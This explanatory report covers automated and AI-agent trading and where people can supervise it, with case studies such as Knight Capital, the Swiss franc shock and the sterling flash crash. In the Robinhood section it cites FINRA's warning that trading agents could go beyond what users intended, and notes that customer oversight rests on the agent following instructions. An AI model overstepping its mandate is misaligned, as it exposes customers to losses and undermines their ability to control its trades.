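# Automated trading without human oversight, and the detection of errors, manipulation and attacks in markets

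## Automated trading and the places where people can supervise it

Automated trading is the use of computer programs to decide on, place and cancel orders in financial markets. Many professional firms now rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, according to *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB). The FMSB is a private body in which firms write standards for the markets where institutions trade with one another. Since May 2026, customers of Robinhood, a large American retail broker, have also been able to let AI agents trade for them without approving each order.

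People still write the trading programs, choose their limits, watch screens and search the records afterwards. But a person who reads an order before it goes out can catch different problems from one who reads about it the next morning. Understanding why requires knowing roughly how a market works and how an order moves through it.

### The order book

Most share exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

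| Price | Shares for sale | Shares wanted |
|---|---|---|
| $10.50 | 1,000 | |
| $10.05 | 500 | |
| $10.02 | 300 | |
| $10.01 | 200 | |
| $9.99 | | 300 |
| $9.98 | | 500 |
| $9.95 | | 1,000 |

The highest buy offer is $9.99 a share and the lowest sell offer is $10.01, so nothing trades yet. The midpoint, $10.00, serves as the current price. A program then sends an order to buy 600 shares immediately, at whatever price that takes. It gets 200 at $10.01, 300 at $10.02 and 100 at $10.05, for $6,013 in all. The lowest remaining sell offer is $10.05, so the midpoint has risen to $10.02. Price impact is how far the price moves for each unit bought or sold. Here the price rose 2 cents for 600 shares, or a third of a cent per hundred.

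Liquidity is how much someone can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that keep buy and sell orders in the book at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. Market makers can also withdraw their orders. If one of them placed the sell orders at $10.02 and $10.05 and cancels them just before the order for 600 arrives, the program gets 200 shares at $10.01 and the other 400 at $10.50. The midpoint jumps to about $10.25. The same order now has twelve times the price impact, though nothing about the company has changed.

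Someone who sees only the price jump cannot tell whether it was caused by good news, a program buying too much or a market maker leaving. The jump is anomalous activity, meaning trading or prices that depart from what people expect, whatever the cause. It is hostile activity only if somebody set out to deceive, exploit or take over other participants or their programs.

### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 60,000 of these shares. Sending the whole order into a book that holds 2,000 would be very expensive, so the fund's broker uses an execution algorithm. FMSB describes one that aims for the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of all the day's trades, with larger trades counting for more. The algorithm splits the order into pieces and sends them out over the day, more when trading is heavy and fewer when it is light.

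The portfolio manager approves the purchase of 60,000 shares. A trader could in principle approve each piece of the order, but that would defeat the purpose of the program. Each piece then goes through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can reject an order before it reaches the market. FMSB lists price collars (which block orders too far from the current price), maximum order sizes, and limits on the position or loss that a program may build up. These checks are separate from any AI model and run between its output and the exchange. People set the limits in advance and take no part when the checks run.

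Once the exchange starts matching the pieces of the order, a trader can watch the purchases and the price. The trader can stop the program by cancelling its waiting orders or using a kill switch, and the exchange can pause all trading in that share with a circuit breaker. Stopping prevents further trades but does not reverse those already made.

Every order and trade leaves a record. In surveillance, a firm, exchange or regulator searches these records for signs of abuse. Usually, software raises alerts and people review them. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, divides a trade into pre-trade, execution and post-trade phases. People can give approval in the pre-trade phase, monitor and stop trading during execution, and review it in the post-trade phase, when the money may already be gone.

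A retail customer who trades through an agent can supervise it at the same four points. The agent connects to the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use external services. In June 2026 Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten functions that an agent could call, including one that simulates an order and returns warnings, one that places it and one that cancels it. The customer can approve an order after the agent simulates it and before the agent places it. She can watch the agent through a notification for each trade and a live activity feed, according to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*. She can stop the agent by disconnecting it with one tap, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, but this does not sell what it has bought. According to the same article,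 Robinhood's support staff can later compare her instructions with what the agent did.

### In the loop, on the loop, unsupervised

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each order or batch of orders before the program sends it. With a human on the loop, the program trades by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In unsupervised trading, no person approves the orders or watches them go out, though a person may have set the goal and limits.

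A person who approves every order her program proposes is in the loop, even if she taps "approve" without reading, because the definition depends only on who has the power to approve or block orders. The definition also allows batch approval, so a single approval for a basket of 500 orders qualifies.

A supervisor who watches forty programs on one screen and can halt any of them is "on the loop". If he checks each program for 15 seconds in turn, a full round takes ten minutes, and each program runs unwatched for nine minutes and 45 seconds of it. A program that sends ten orders a second would send 5,850 orders in that time. In practice he would rely on alarms, and would then see only what their designer chose to flag. Because the term applies equally to someone who watches a single program all day, one has to ask of any real trading desk how many programs each person watches and what would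 appear on the screen.

A customer may give an agent a goal and then go to sleep. While she sleeps, her trading is unsupervised, even if the agent sends notifications to her silenced phone. When she watches the activity feed at lunch the next day and can disconnect the agent, she is on the loop. If the agent had needed her approval for each order, she would have been in the loop all night, and no order would have gone out until she woke up. The three terms therefore describe how trading is supervised at a given time, not the product itself.

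The broker does not supervise the agent while the customer sleeps either, whatever the law may require. Robinhood states on its product page for trading agents, *Put institutional power to work*, that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents.

Descriptions of Robinhood's approval step conflict. In its launch statement of 27 May, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate". Four months later the company added agents inside its app, and Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described final approval as something users could opt for. At the end of October, Robinhood's product page listed approvals as "turned on by default". The company's page is the better guide to its settings, and whether approval is opt-in or on by default matters because many people never change default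 settings.

The step looks weaker for agents that customers connect from outside. Robinhood warns that an agent can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. Simulating an order and placing it are separate functions, so an agent can apparently place an order without simulating it first. If so, the customer's oversight depends on the agent following her instructions, whereas the professional controls that FMSB describes work whether or not the model complies.

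### Decisions that move upstream

A customer who is asleep when her agent trades has still made some of the decisions in advance, and how many depends on her instruction. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives a sample instruction that tells the agent to buy $100 of a share called ROAR whenever its price drops by 2% or more in a day. The customer has chosen the share, the amount and the trigger, so the agent only has to check the price. Another sample asks for a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, to be found through news and industry reports. In that case, the customer has chosen a theme and the agent chooses the companies.

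People also set limits before the agent trades. The agent can trade only in its dedicated account, so as long as it only buys shares with the money there, the customer cannot lose more than she put in. Roberts reports that users can also cap how much the agent trades at a time. AFM says more generally that the choices people build into a system's objectives and constraints shape the integrity of the market, as does the data the system takes in. On this view, people now set the system's mandate instead of deciding on individual orders.

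A mandate covers only what its author foresaw. If ROAR falls 2% a day for ten trading days, the agent spends $1,000 while the price loses 18%, whether the whole market is sliding or the company's auditors have just resigned. A person asked to approve the fifth purchase might want to know why the price kept falling, or might approve it without asking. An agent can also misread its mandate. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, FINRA, the regulator of American brokers, warned in its 2026 supervisory report that agents could go beyond what a user intended.

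### Three kinds of program, and their speed

Trading programs differ in how far a person can check them in advance. A trading algorithm decides on or places orders by rules its makers wrote, and a competent reader of the code can work out what it will do in a given situation. A learning algorithm forms its own rules by trial and error from profit and loss. Its makers choose the reward, the data and the permitted actions, but the resulting rules are encoded in a large set of fitted numbers, so the makers have to check the program by testing it rather than reading it. A trading agent is a system that uses a large language model to read information, make decisions and place orders towards a stated goal. How the model will apply that goal on an unusual day is about as hard to predict as the behaviour of a learning algorithm, although the agent looks easier to check because its goal is written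 in plain English.

Whether a program uses AI does not determine which of these groups it belongs to. If the pension fund's execution algorithm takes its volume forecast from a machine-learning model but splits and times the order by fixed rules, it is still a trading algorithm. An agent that carries out the ROAR instruction does work that a few lines of ordinary code could do. FMSB likewise argues that the risk comes more from the scope and complexity of the task than from the technique, and that firms should put more effort into monitoring models' outputs as the models become harder to interpret.

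The programs differ even more in speed. The fastest trading algorithms respond to a change in the order book within microseconds (millionths of a second). A person needs around a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and far longer to read and understand an alert. A program that takes ten microseconds per decision can make 25,000 decisions in that quarter of a second. People can't approve such orders one at a time, but they can set limits beforehand and watch the results.

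Trading agents are slow by comparison. A language model may take seconds to read a few pages and answer, and an agent that searches the news, calls several functions and checks its work can take minutes. An order that took three minutes to prepare can usually wait ten seconds for a person to approve it. When no person approves an agent's orders, it is usually because the customer is busy, is asleep or bought the service to avoid being asked, and seldom because a person would be too slow. However, Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may "move quickly" and be hard to stop in real time, and an agent with a plan can send many orders in succession.

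### Who uses what in late 2026

Professional firms routinely use trading algorithms. In February 2026 FMSB reported that AI was most commonly used in small modules of larger systems, such as those that estimate liquidity, forecast prices or recommend an exchange. FMSB's members kept systems containing AI under human supervision, which in the terms used above puts a human on the loop. To FMSB's knowledge, generative AI, which includes language models, was not being used to trade directly. Its list of sample uses did include bots that can act on a person's behalf, among the more experimental entries.

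That account warrants some caution. It rests on discussions with FMSB's members, not on a count of systems. Those firms gain if regulators conclude that existing controls suffice, and a firm with a profitable autonomous system has little reason to describe it. The account is also eight months old, and the field changes quickly. Still, AFM, a regulator without the same interest, took a similar view in April, when it wrote of trading agents at scale as something supervisors should prepare for.

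Robinhood opened its platform to customers' agents the following month. By early July customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts, according to The Information. By late September more than 150,000 customers had one, according to Roberts, who cites the company. That is about half a percent of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers. Nearly all of them opened their agent accounts before Robinhood introduced in-app agents, which run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and require no technical skill. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents.

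Agents control only small sums so far. On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said agentic accounts held over $250 million, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the whole platform. It averages about $1,700 for each of 150,000 customers, or less if the number of customers had grown by then. Tenev also said that use and trading were accelerating.

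Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. If these were all trades, each customer with an account would average 200 a day, which is hard to believe for accounts this size. The figure may well include requests for prices and balances. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information that customers mostly used the accounts to experiment. Some seemed to use them more for research than for trades, he said, and others set agents against each other or against themselves.

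Roberts describes a feature called Loops that would let an in-app agent run a strategy overnight while the customer sleeps. At the end of October, Robinhood's page still marked it "Coming soon", but customers could already do this with an outside agent and the right instructions. The published figures don't separate customers who approve each order from those who have told their agents not to ask for approval, so the number who trade unsupervised, in the strict sense, could be a small part of the 150,000 or most of them.

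## What human traders notice, and when they are too slow

When a customer lets her agent trade overnight, she gives up whatever she would have noticed had she stayed awake. The argument that removing people weakens detection has four premises:

1. Some dangerous events fit no rule that anyone wrote in advance.
2. People who know the context recognise some of these events.
3. They can act before most of the damage happens.
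4. Nothing automatic does the same work when they are gone.

All four conditions have to hold for the same event. A trader who works out the next morning that someone manipulated a price is too late to prevent the loss. Nor does it help for a trader to stop a program within seconds if an automatic limit would have stopped it at the same moment.

Much of the evidence comes from two natural experiments. In one, a central bank's surprise announcement reached human and algorithmic traders at the same moment. In the other, a pandemic emptied a trading floor. Researchers measured liquidity and the accuracy of prices in both cases, but these are not measures of detection, since a dealer with more money to risk can improve liquidity without noticing anything.

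### An event outside the rules

In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs, and that it would buy foreign currency without limit to prevent this. More than three years later, on 12 January 2015, a member of the bank's governing board still called this floor the cornerstone of monetary policy. Three days after that, at 9:30 GMT, the bank dropped it without warning. The franc rose about 41% in 20 minutes and gave back more than 60% of that rise in the next 20, according to *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

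People who wrote trading algorithms while the policy stood had little reason to include a rule for its end. But a very simple rule could have caught a warning sign in the order book. Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied the records of EBS, the main electronic platform for trading francs, in *Judgment Day*. Before the announcement, the EBS book held orders to buy more than 450 million euros, which they presume came from the SNB. Those orders vanished at 9:29:45, 15 seconds before the announcement, and the price hardly moved until 9:30:44. For almost a minute, anyone who could see the book could see that the orders were gone, yet neither people nor programs pushed the euro below 1.20.

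A few lines of code can raise an alarm when most of the buy orders disappear. The alarm doesn't show whether the Swiss National Bank's computer has failed, the bank is about to replace its orders, or it has changed its policy, and a trader should respond differently to each. So the premise about unforeseen events holds in a narrower form, because an event can trigger a rule and still have a cause that the rule's author never considered.

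### Who steadied the franc

EBS records whether each order came from a keyboard or directly from a computer, so Breedon and colleagues could tell which traders were human. They also separated banks' algorithms, which mostly carry out client orders and hedges, from the proprietary algorithms of hedge funds and similar firms. They compared 15 January with the eight trading days before it.

| Euro–franc trading | Supplied the waiting order: before | 15 Jan | Moved the price: before | 15 Jan | Moved it lastingly: before | 15 Jan |
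|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 68% | 17% | 1% | 4% | 69% |
| Banks' algorithms | 54% | 25% | 45% | 91% | under 1% | 18% |
| Proprietary algorithms | 7% | 7% | 38% | 8% | 32% | 1% |

The first pair of columns shows the share of volume for which each group had an order waiting in the book. For the second pair, the researchers squared each price change between consecutive trades and credited it to whoever sent the order that triggered the trade. For the last pair, they removed some of the most extreme price changes, then used a statistical model meant to separate lasting changes from those that soon reverse. These last columns don't add up to 100% because some lasting changes came from news rather than from any group's orders.

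Banks' algorithms therefore caused most of the day's turbulence, while people supplied most of the liquidity and their trades carried most of the lasting information. People also supplied liquidity more cheaply that day. The median gap between the trade price and the midpoint was 0.92 hundredths of a percent for people, 1.22 for banks' algorithms and 1.91 for proprietary algorithms. Before the event, it was 0.21 for all three groups.

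The figures for people include the SNB, whose staff traded by keyboard, but the result doesn't seem to depend on the SNB's trades. Orders for about 4 billion euros appeared at 9:53, almost certainly from the SNB. The result was similar in the 23 minutes before that, when the SNB seems to have stayed out of the market. In those minutes, people supplied the waiting orders for 51% of the volume and sent the triggering orders for only 21%. Breedon and colleagues' main result also held when they removed the trades that looked like the SNB's from the full day.

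It is harder to show that the human traders had recognised anything. Banks' option positions required them to sell about 4.5 billion euros for every 1% that the euro fell, and banks commonly do such hedging through algorithms. A human trader with the same position would have faced the same pressure to sell. Part of the human contribution may also have come from slowness. A trader who is too slow to cancel an old order counts as supplying liquidity when a faster trader trades against it, and the figures do not distinguish her from a dealer who judged that the franc had risen too far.

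The published version, *Judgment day* (2023), is more relevant to detection. Breedon and colleagues argue there that the SNB helped more by signalling than by trading. It kept repricing its huge orders, so very few of them traded, but everyone could see that it was back. Human traders could interpret this signal most easily, which "perhaps" explains why they were important in steadying the market. This is a good example of people using context that a program's author had not supplied. But the signal can't explain why people were already supplying liquidity before 9:53, when there was no signal yet.

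### The empty trading floor

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) is the only one of 13 registered American exchanges that still has human floor traders. It closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, a fully electronic exchange, before and after the closure. This comparison cancels out any rise in trading costs that the pandemic caused on both exchanges, leaving the part specific to NYSE.

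The gap between buying and selling prices widened for NYSE shares relative to the Nasdaq shares. University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that pricing errors, or differences between price and estimated value, rose by 2–6%. In their 2020 draft, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, the researchers split the day into half-hours and found the largest effects around the opening and closing auctions, when the exchange collects orders and matches them at a single price. They argue that the work around these auctions is the least routine of the day and so the hardest to automate.

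The closure removed less human judgement than it may seem. About 80% of volume was already electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). The designated market makers, firms with a duty to keep trading orderly in the shares assigned to them, kept working from other locations. Only the floor brokers, who handle orders for clients, had to stop trading. The experiment therefore tests the effects of sharing a room and of having floor brokers, not the effect of human supervision.

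The floor reopened in stages, which helped Brogaard and colleagues look for the cause. About 80 brokers, a quarter of the total, came back on 26 May, according to SIFMA (2020), the securities industry's trade association. Some market makers' staff followed on 17 June. They could trade manually but not accept spoken bids and offers, according to Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020). The researchers concluded that people on the floor pass on information that electronic trading does not carry. Roesch also credits the discretion that clients give their brokers.

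An earlier change at the exchange had similar results. When NYSE moved much of its trading off the floor at the end of 2006, execution became faster but trading costs and short-lived price swings increased, according to *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*.

Hu and Murphy studied the same 2020 closure and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the closing auction. Before the auction, the exchange publishes a running estimate of the closing price. The Congressional Research Service reports that they found this estimate became more accurate once the floor had shut. Their paper *Vestigial Tails?* also shows that price changes in the closing auction reverse more often on NYSE than on Nasdaq, a sign that the auction price was wrong. They point to the floor brokers' privilege of submitting late orders. According to an earlier draft, the published estimate leaves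 these orders out until five minutes before the close. A broker's discretion over them may therefore help her client but surprise other traders.

Both findings can be true, because Brogaard and colleagues measured trading across the whole day and Hu and Murphy measured the closing price. But together they make it unsafe to conclude that people improve markets in general. The timing also adds some doubt, because the floor closed during a historic fall in share prices, and the comparison with Nasdaq fails if the pandemic affected NYSE's companies differently from Nasdaq's.

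A separate natural experiment suggests that a duty to keep quoting can matter as much as judgement. In July 2015, technical faults halted two exchanges in the same week. Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi (2017), in *Designated market makers still matter*, found that liquidity fell across the whole market when the halt removed designated market makers, but did not change when it removed only voluntary traders. Programs can carry out much of this duty. However, it can't explain the 2020 result by itself, because the market makers still had it while they worked remotely.

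None of these studies counted the errors or frauds that floor traders spotted. Exchange staff also cause anomalies. Taipei Times (2023) reported that in January 2023 an NYSE employee failed to shut down a backup system properly. Shares in more than 250 companies swung wildly at the opening, some by 25 percentage points within minutes, and the exchange cancelled thousands of trades.

### Thirty-eight seconds at midnight

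Even a trader who would recognise a dangerous event needs time to act. On 7 October 2016, shortly after midnight in London, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar. BIS reconstructed the fall from trading records:

| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | The pound starts to fall from $1.26 |
| 00:07:13 | The *Financial Times* publishes an article on France's demands over Brexit |
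| 00:07:15 | The pound reaches $1.24; the futures exchange pauses for ten seconds |
| 00:07:34 | The pound reaches $1.20; buy orders run out on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | The pound trades at $1.1491, its low on the Reuters platform |
| about 00:20 | The price settles about 2.2% below where it started |

A trader with an alarm set at $1.24 would have had 26 seconds before the low. That is enough time to stop her own program, if she was at her desk and had decided beforehand to stop it before investigating, but hardly enough to learn why the price was falling. If she had looked for a reason, she might well have found the *Financial Times* article that early commentary blamed, although the fall had begun ten seconds before the article appeared and the French president's comments in it were already public. Even with months of work and access to trading records, the central banks behind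 the report could not rule out a typing error or deliberate manipulation.

BIS gives people a larger role in the minutes that followed. The pound's main traders were asleep, and some firms had left trading in it to staff in Asia who knew the currency less well. According to market participants, these staff probably had lower risk limits and may have known less about which algorithms suited the conditions. BIS concludes that this may have deepened the fall and delayed the recovery. In its simple model, the time of day and the size of the move account for the wider trading spreads of the first minute. Spreads then became wider than the model predicts, which fits the idea that experienced staff would have helped once they had time to act. This is weak support, though, because the model explains only a small part of the usual variation in spreads.

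Some traders also held back because they feared breaking conduct rules by trading so far from recent prices. Many institutions told BIS that they were content to have withdrawn, even though buying pounds near the low would have been very profitable. They had noticed that something was wrong and protected themselves, which can count as successful supervision for a firm but left the market with fewer buyers.

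Other currency moves in BIS's comparison left more time to react. The New Zealand dollar fell 10% in about two minutes in August 2015, and the South African rand fell 8% in ten minutes in January 2016. The franc took 20 minutes to reach its peak. A competent person at a desk has some chance of acting during any of these moves, and a better chance during the last two.

### Faster than anyone can react

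Many price movements are far shorter. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a crash when, within 1.5 seconds, a price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and fell by more than 0.8%. A spike was the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or around 14 per trading day.

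Johnson and colleagues found that crashes and spikes lasting less than about one second were much more frequent than longer ones, and that their sizes followed a different pattern. They note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that she is in trouble. They interpret the change below one second as a shift from a market in which people and machines interact to one in which only machines can.

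Their method doesn't identify what caused any particular event, and the "machine ecology" is an interpretation. A single large order can produce the same sequence of ticks by filling at successively higher prices in a thin order book, as the order for 600 shares did in the earlier example. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attributed most of the events they studied to orders that sweep through several exchanges at once. Whichever explanation is right, the events were too fast for a supervisor to intervene.

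### Watching when almost nothing happens

It is optimistic to assume that a trader is always alert and looking at the right screen. During the Second World War, radar operators missed signals as their shifts went on, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth later reproduced the problem in a laboratory. His subjects watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and had to report an occasional double step. They became worse at detecting these within half an hour.

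Lisanne Bainbridge drew on that work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on control rooms in industrial sites such as chemical plants and steel mills. She argued that designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person gets little practice at the task but has to take over when it is hardest. If the machine also decides faster or uses more information than the person can, the person cannot check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Her argument also fits a trader supervising a fast algorithm fairly well.

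Reliable automation makes human supervisors more likely to miss errors. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did very well with either system. A trading supervisor who has to watch forty programs and answer a telephone is more like the volunteers who also had to fly. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found the same tendency in experts, and found that simple practice did not remove it.

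More recent work covers people who approve a machine's proposals, as a human in the loop does. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. They could all see the scan and take as much time as they wanted. A customer who approves her agent's share purchases usually knows much less about the company than a radiologist knows about scans.

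These results come from laboratories, cockpits and hospitals, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold on a trading desk. Traders have money at stake, and watching a volatile market is less monotonous than watching Mackworth's dial. But volatility also creates a problem by setting off alarms at the same time. Professionals do dismiss warnings, as a Citigroup trader did in May 2022 before sending a mistaken order.

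### What firms automate, and what they leave to people

Trading firms know about these weaknesses and don't rely on someone watching a screen. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews with market participants and on fieldwork inside an algorithmic trading firm. It compares careful trading firms with organisations such as aircraft carriers, which run dangerous and complicated operations with few accidents because staff treat small irregularities as possible signs of something worse. Besides reacting quickly, people in such a firm investigate odd results that no alarm flagged, and they change the program or its limits before the next trading day.

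Min and Borch also found that a firm that stops its program at the first sign of trouble makes itself safer but takes its orders out of the market. If many firms do this together, liquidity disappears when others most need it. This closely fits BIS's account of the pound, in which automated market makers widened their spreads and then stopped, much as human dealers would have. Some firms withdrew their human traders before they withdrew their programs.

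By 2016, therefore, machines already made many of the decisions to stop trading. BIS reports that firms' halts lasted between two and 30 minutes. Some programs resumed automatically once conditions calmed, but many needed a manager's permission. The manager had minutes to telephone colleagues and judge whether the prices on the screen were real again. These restart decisions are the best place in the sterling episode to look for human judgement that firms had not automated. The premise about replacement therefore fails for simple stops but holds better for decisions about what prices mean.

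Abnormal trades are harder to recognise when a program learns its own rules, because its supervisor may not know why it normally buys or sells. *Toward a sociology of machine learning explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) describes a firm that traded with a deep neural network, a model built from many layers of fitted numbers. The firm's staff struggled to explain the model's predictions.

### Which events a person can catch

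A person on the loop can catch an event only if she can notice it, check it and stop the program before most of the damage happens. Suppose she needs five seconds to notice, two minutes to check by telephone and five seconds to stop the program. In the fall of the pound, she would have had 26 seconds left after her alarm, which is enough time to stop the program but not to call first. In the fall of the rand, she would have had time to call and then stop it.

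Whether a trader can detect a problem depends as much on the evidence she has as on the time. She can see some problems on her own screen, such as her program buying the same share over and over. For others she needs outside information, such as whether a central bank has changed its policy. To prove manipulation, she may need to know who placed and cancelled orders at other firms, which she cannot see however much time she has. The boundaries below are estimates based on the cases above, and they assume that she is awake, attentive and authorized to stop the program.

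| Time before most of the damage | Evidence on her own screen | One fact from outside | Other firms' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Cannot catch it | Cannot catch it | Cannot catch it |
| 1 second to 1 minute | Can stop her program if an alarm sounds early | Can stop on suspicion, but not check first | Can stop on suspicion, but not identify the cause |
| 1 to 30 minutes | Can usually catch it | Can catch it if she knows where to look or whom to call | Can stop on suspicion, but not identify the cause |
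| Hours or days | Can catch it even if she was away at the start | Can catch it, with time to check several sources | Can report it; an exchange or regulator has to establish the cause |

When a person must approve each order, the order waits for her, so she can reject a purchase of 10,000 shares that should have been 100 however fast the market is moving. She still has to notice the extra zeros, and she sees only her own program's orders. If someone else has manipulated the market price shown in the preview, the order may look sensible to her.

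## Trading errors that nobody stopped in time

A trading error is a trade that the firm or customer behind it did not want, such as an order for 10,000 shares that should have been for 100. A bad strategy loses money on trades that its owner did want. Manipulators also want the trades they make, but they trade to mislead other people. The three differ in intention, so the result of a trade can't show which one occurred, and the order for 10,000 shares is still an error if the price then rises.

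Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, built a trading agent on Anthropic's Claude model and gave it $100,000 of pretend money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026). The agent kept choosing large, steady companies, so he repeatedly pushed it towards riskier trades. The account then gained about 7% in 30 days, with falls of up to 22% along the way. Those falls came from the strategy he had asked for, but an alarm set at a 20% loss would still have gone off.

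Errors are harder to define when instructions are looser. If a customer tells her agent to buy $100 of ROAR after each 2% fall and it buys a different share, anyone can see the mistake, and a few lines of code can detect it. If she asks for a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers and dislikes the result, she may not be able to tell whether the agent misunderstood her or chose badly.

### What gives an error away

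The most specific sign of a trading error is a mismatch between the orders a program receives and the orders it sends. If a pension fund orders 60,000 shares, the shares its broker buys for that order should never total more than 60,000. Checking this takes only simple arithmetic and doesn't require a view about the market.

The rate at which a program sends orders can also help detect errors, though someone has to decide what rate is normal. In May 2021 Citigroup's London trading firm began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one client and one share, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of banks in Britain. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's own monitors missed the surge because they relied on notifications from a control that a software bug had disabled four months earlier. An IT team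 got another desk's approval and finished cancelling the client's order by 14:45, after the program had sent 1,066,493 orders to the exchange. At a steady 600 a second, sending that many takes just under half an hour, so the exchange probably took about 12 minutes to notice and Citigroup another 18 to stop.

Unexpected positions and sudden losses are harder to interpret, since a person has to know what the position should have been. A jump in the market price is the vaguest signal, because anyone's trading could have caused it.

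### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker whose trading, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, called SMARS, took in customers' orders ("parent" orders) and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new program for retail orders, and Knight had written new code so that its customers could take part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, later reconstructed what went wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years:

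1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted how many shares had been bought or sold. Power Peg had relied on this count to know when to stop, and nobody retested it.
3. For the new program, Knight reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. "Yes" had once started Power Peg and would now start the new code.
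4. In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check, and nobody did.

On the morning of the launch, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had no count of the shares already traded. Even after filling a customer's order for 500 shares, the server would go on trading. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received this information.

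In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares. That is about 1.9 million shares per customer order and roughly 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of single orders would have let nearly all of these trades through.

Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The emails began at about 8:01, when the missed server's fault started to affect some orders meant for early trading. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC calls them a potential opportunity to find the fault, which seems fair, although "disabled" sounds reassuring unless the reader knows that Power Peg should no longer have been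 on the servers.

Once the market opened, senior staff did notice a large position building up in the "33 Account", where Knight put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. This was a plain example of the mismatch signal, but the account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The screen they were watching gave no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limit. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

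That limit was $2 million. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others by mistake. At the average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second, and at a tenth of that rate, in eight seconds. But nothing connected the limit to the router, so passing it did not affect the orders.

The technology team then tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, perhaps because they suspected it was causing the problem. Without it, incoming orders carrying the flag began to trigger Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

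Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes. This is only an average, because the loss depended on the prices at which Knight could later get rid of the shares, and the errors came faster after the attempted repair. At that rate, stopping after the two minutes and ten seconds assumed in the earlier example would have limited the loss to about $22 million. Knight's staff had time to stop the trading and could see the evidence on their screens, but they kept the router connected while they investigated.

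In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight had automatic checks, but most examined orders before they reached SMARS. The 212 customer orders were valid, so these checks had no reason to reject them. SMARS had no check that compared the orders it sent out with those it had received.

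Knight could have found such gaps after an earlier error. In October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake. It later paid $12 million to settle with the SEC. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks.

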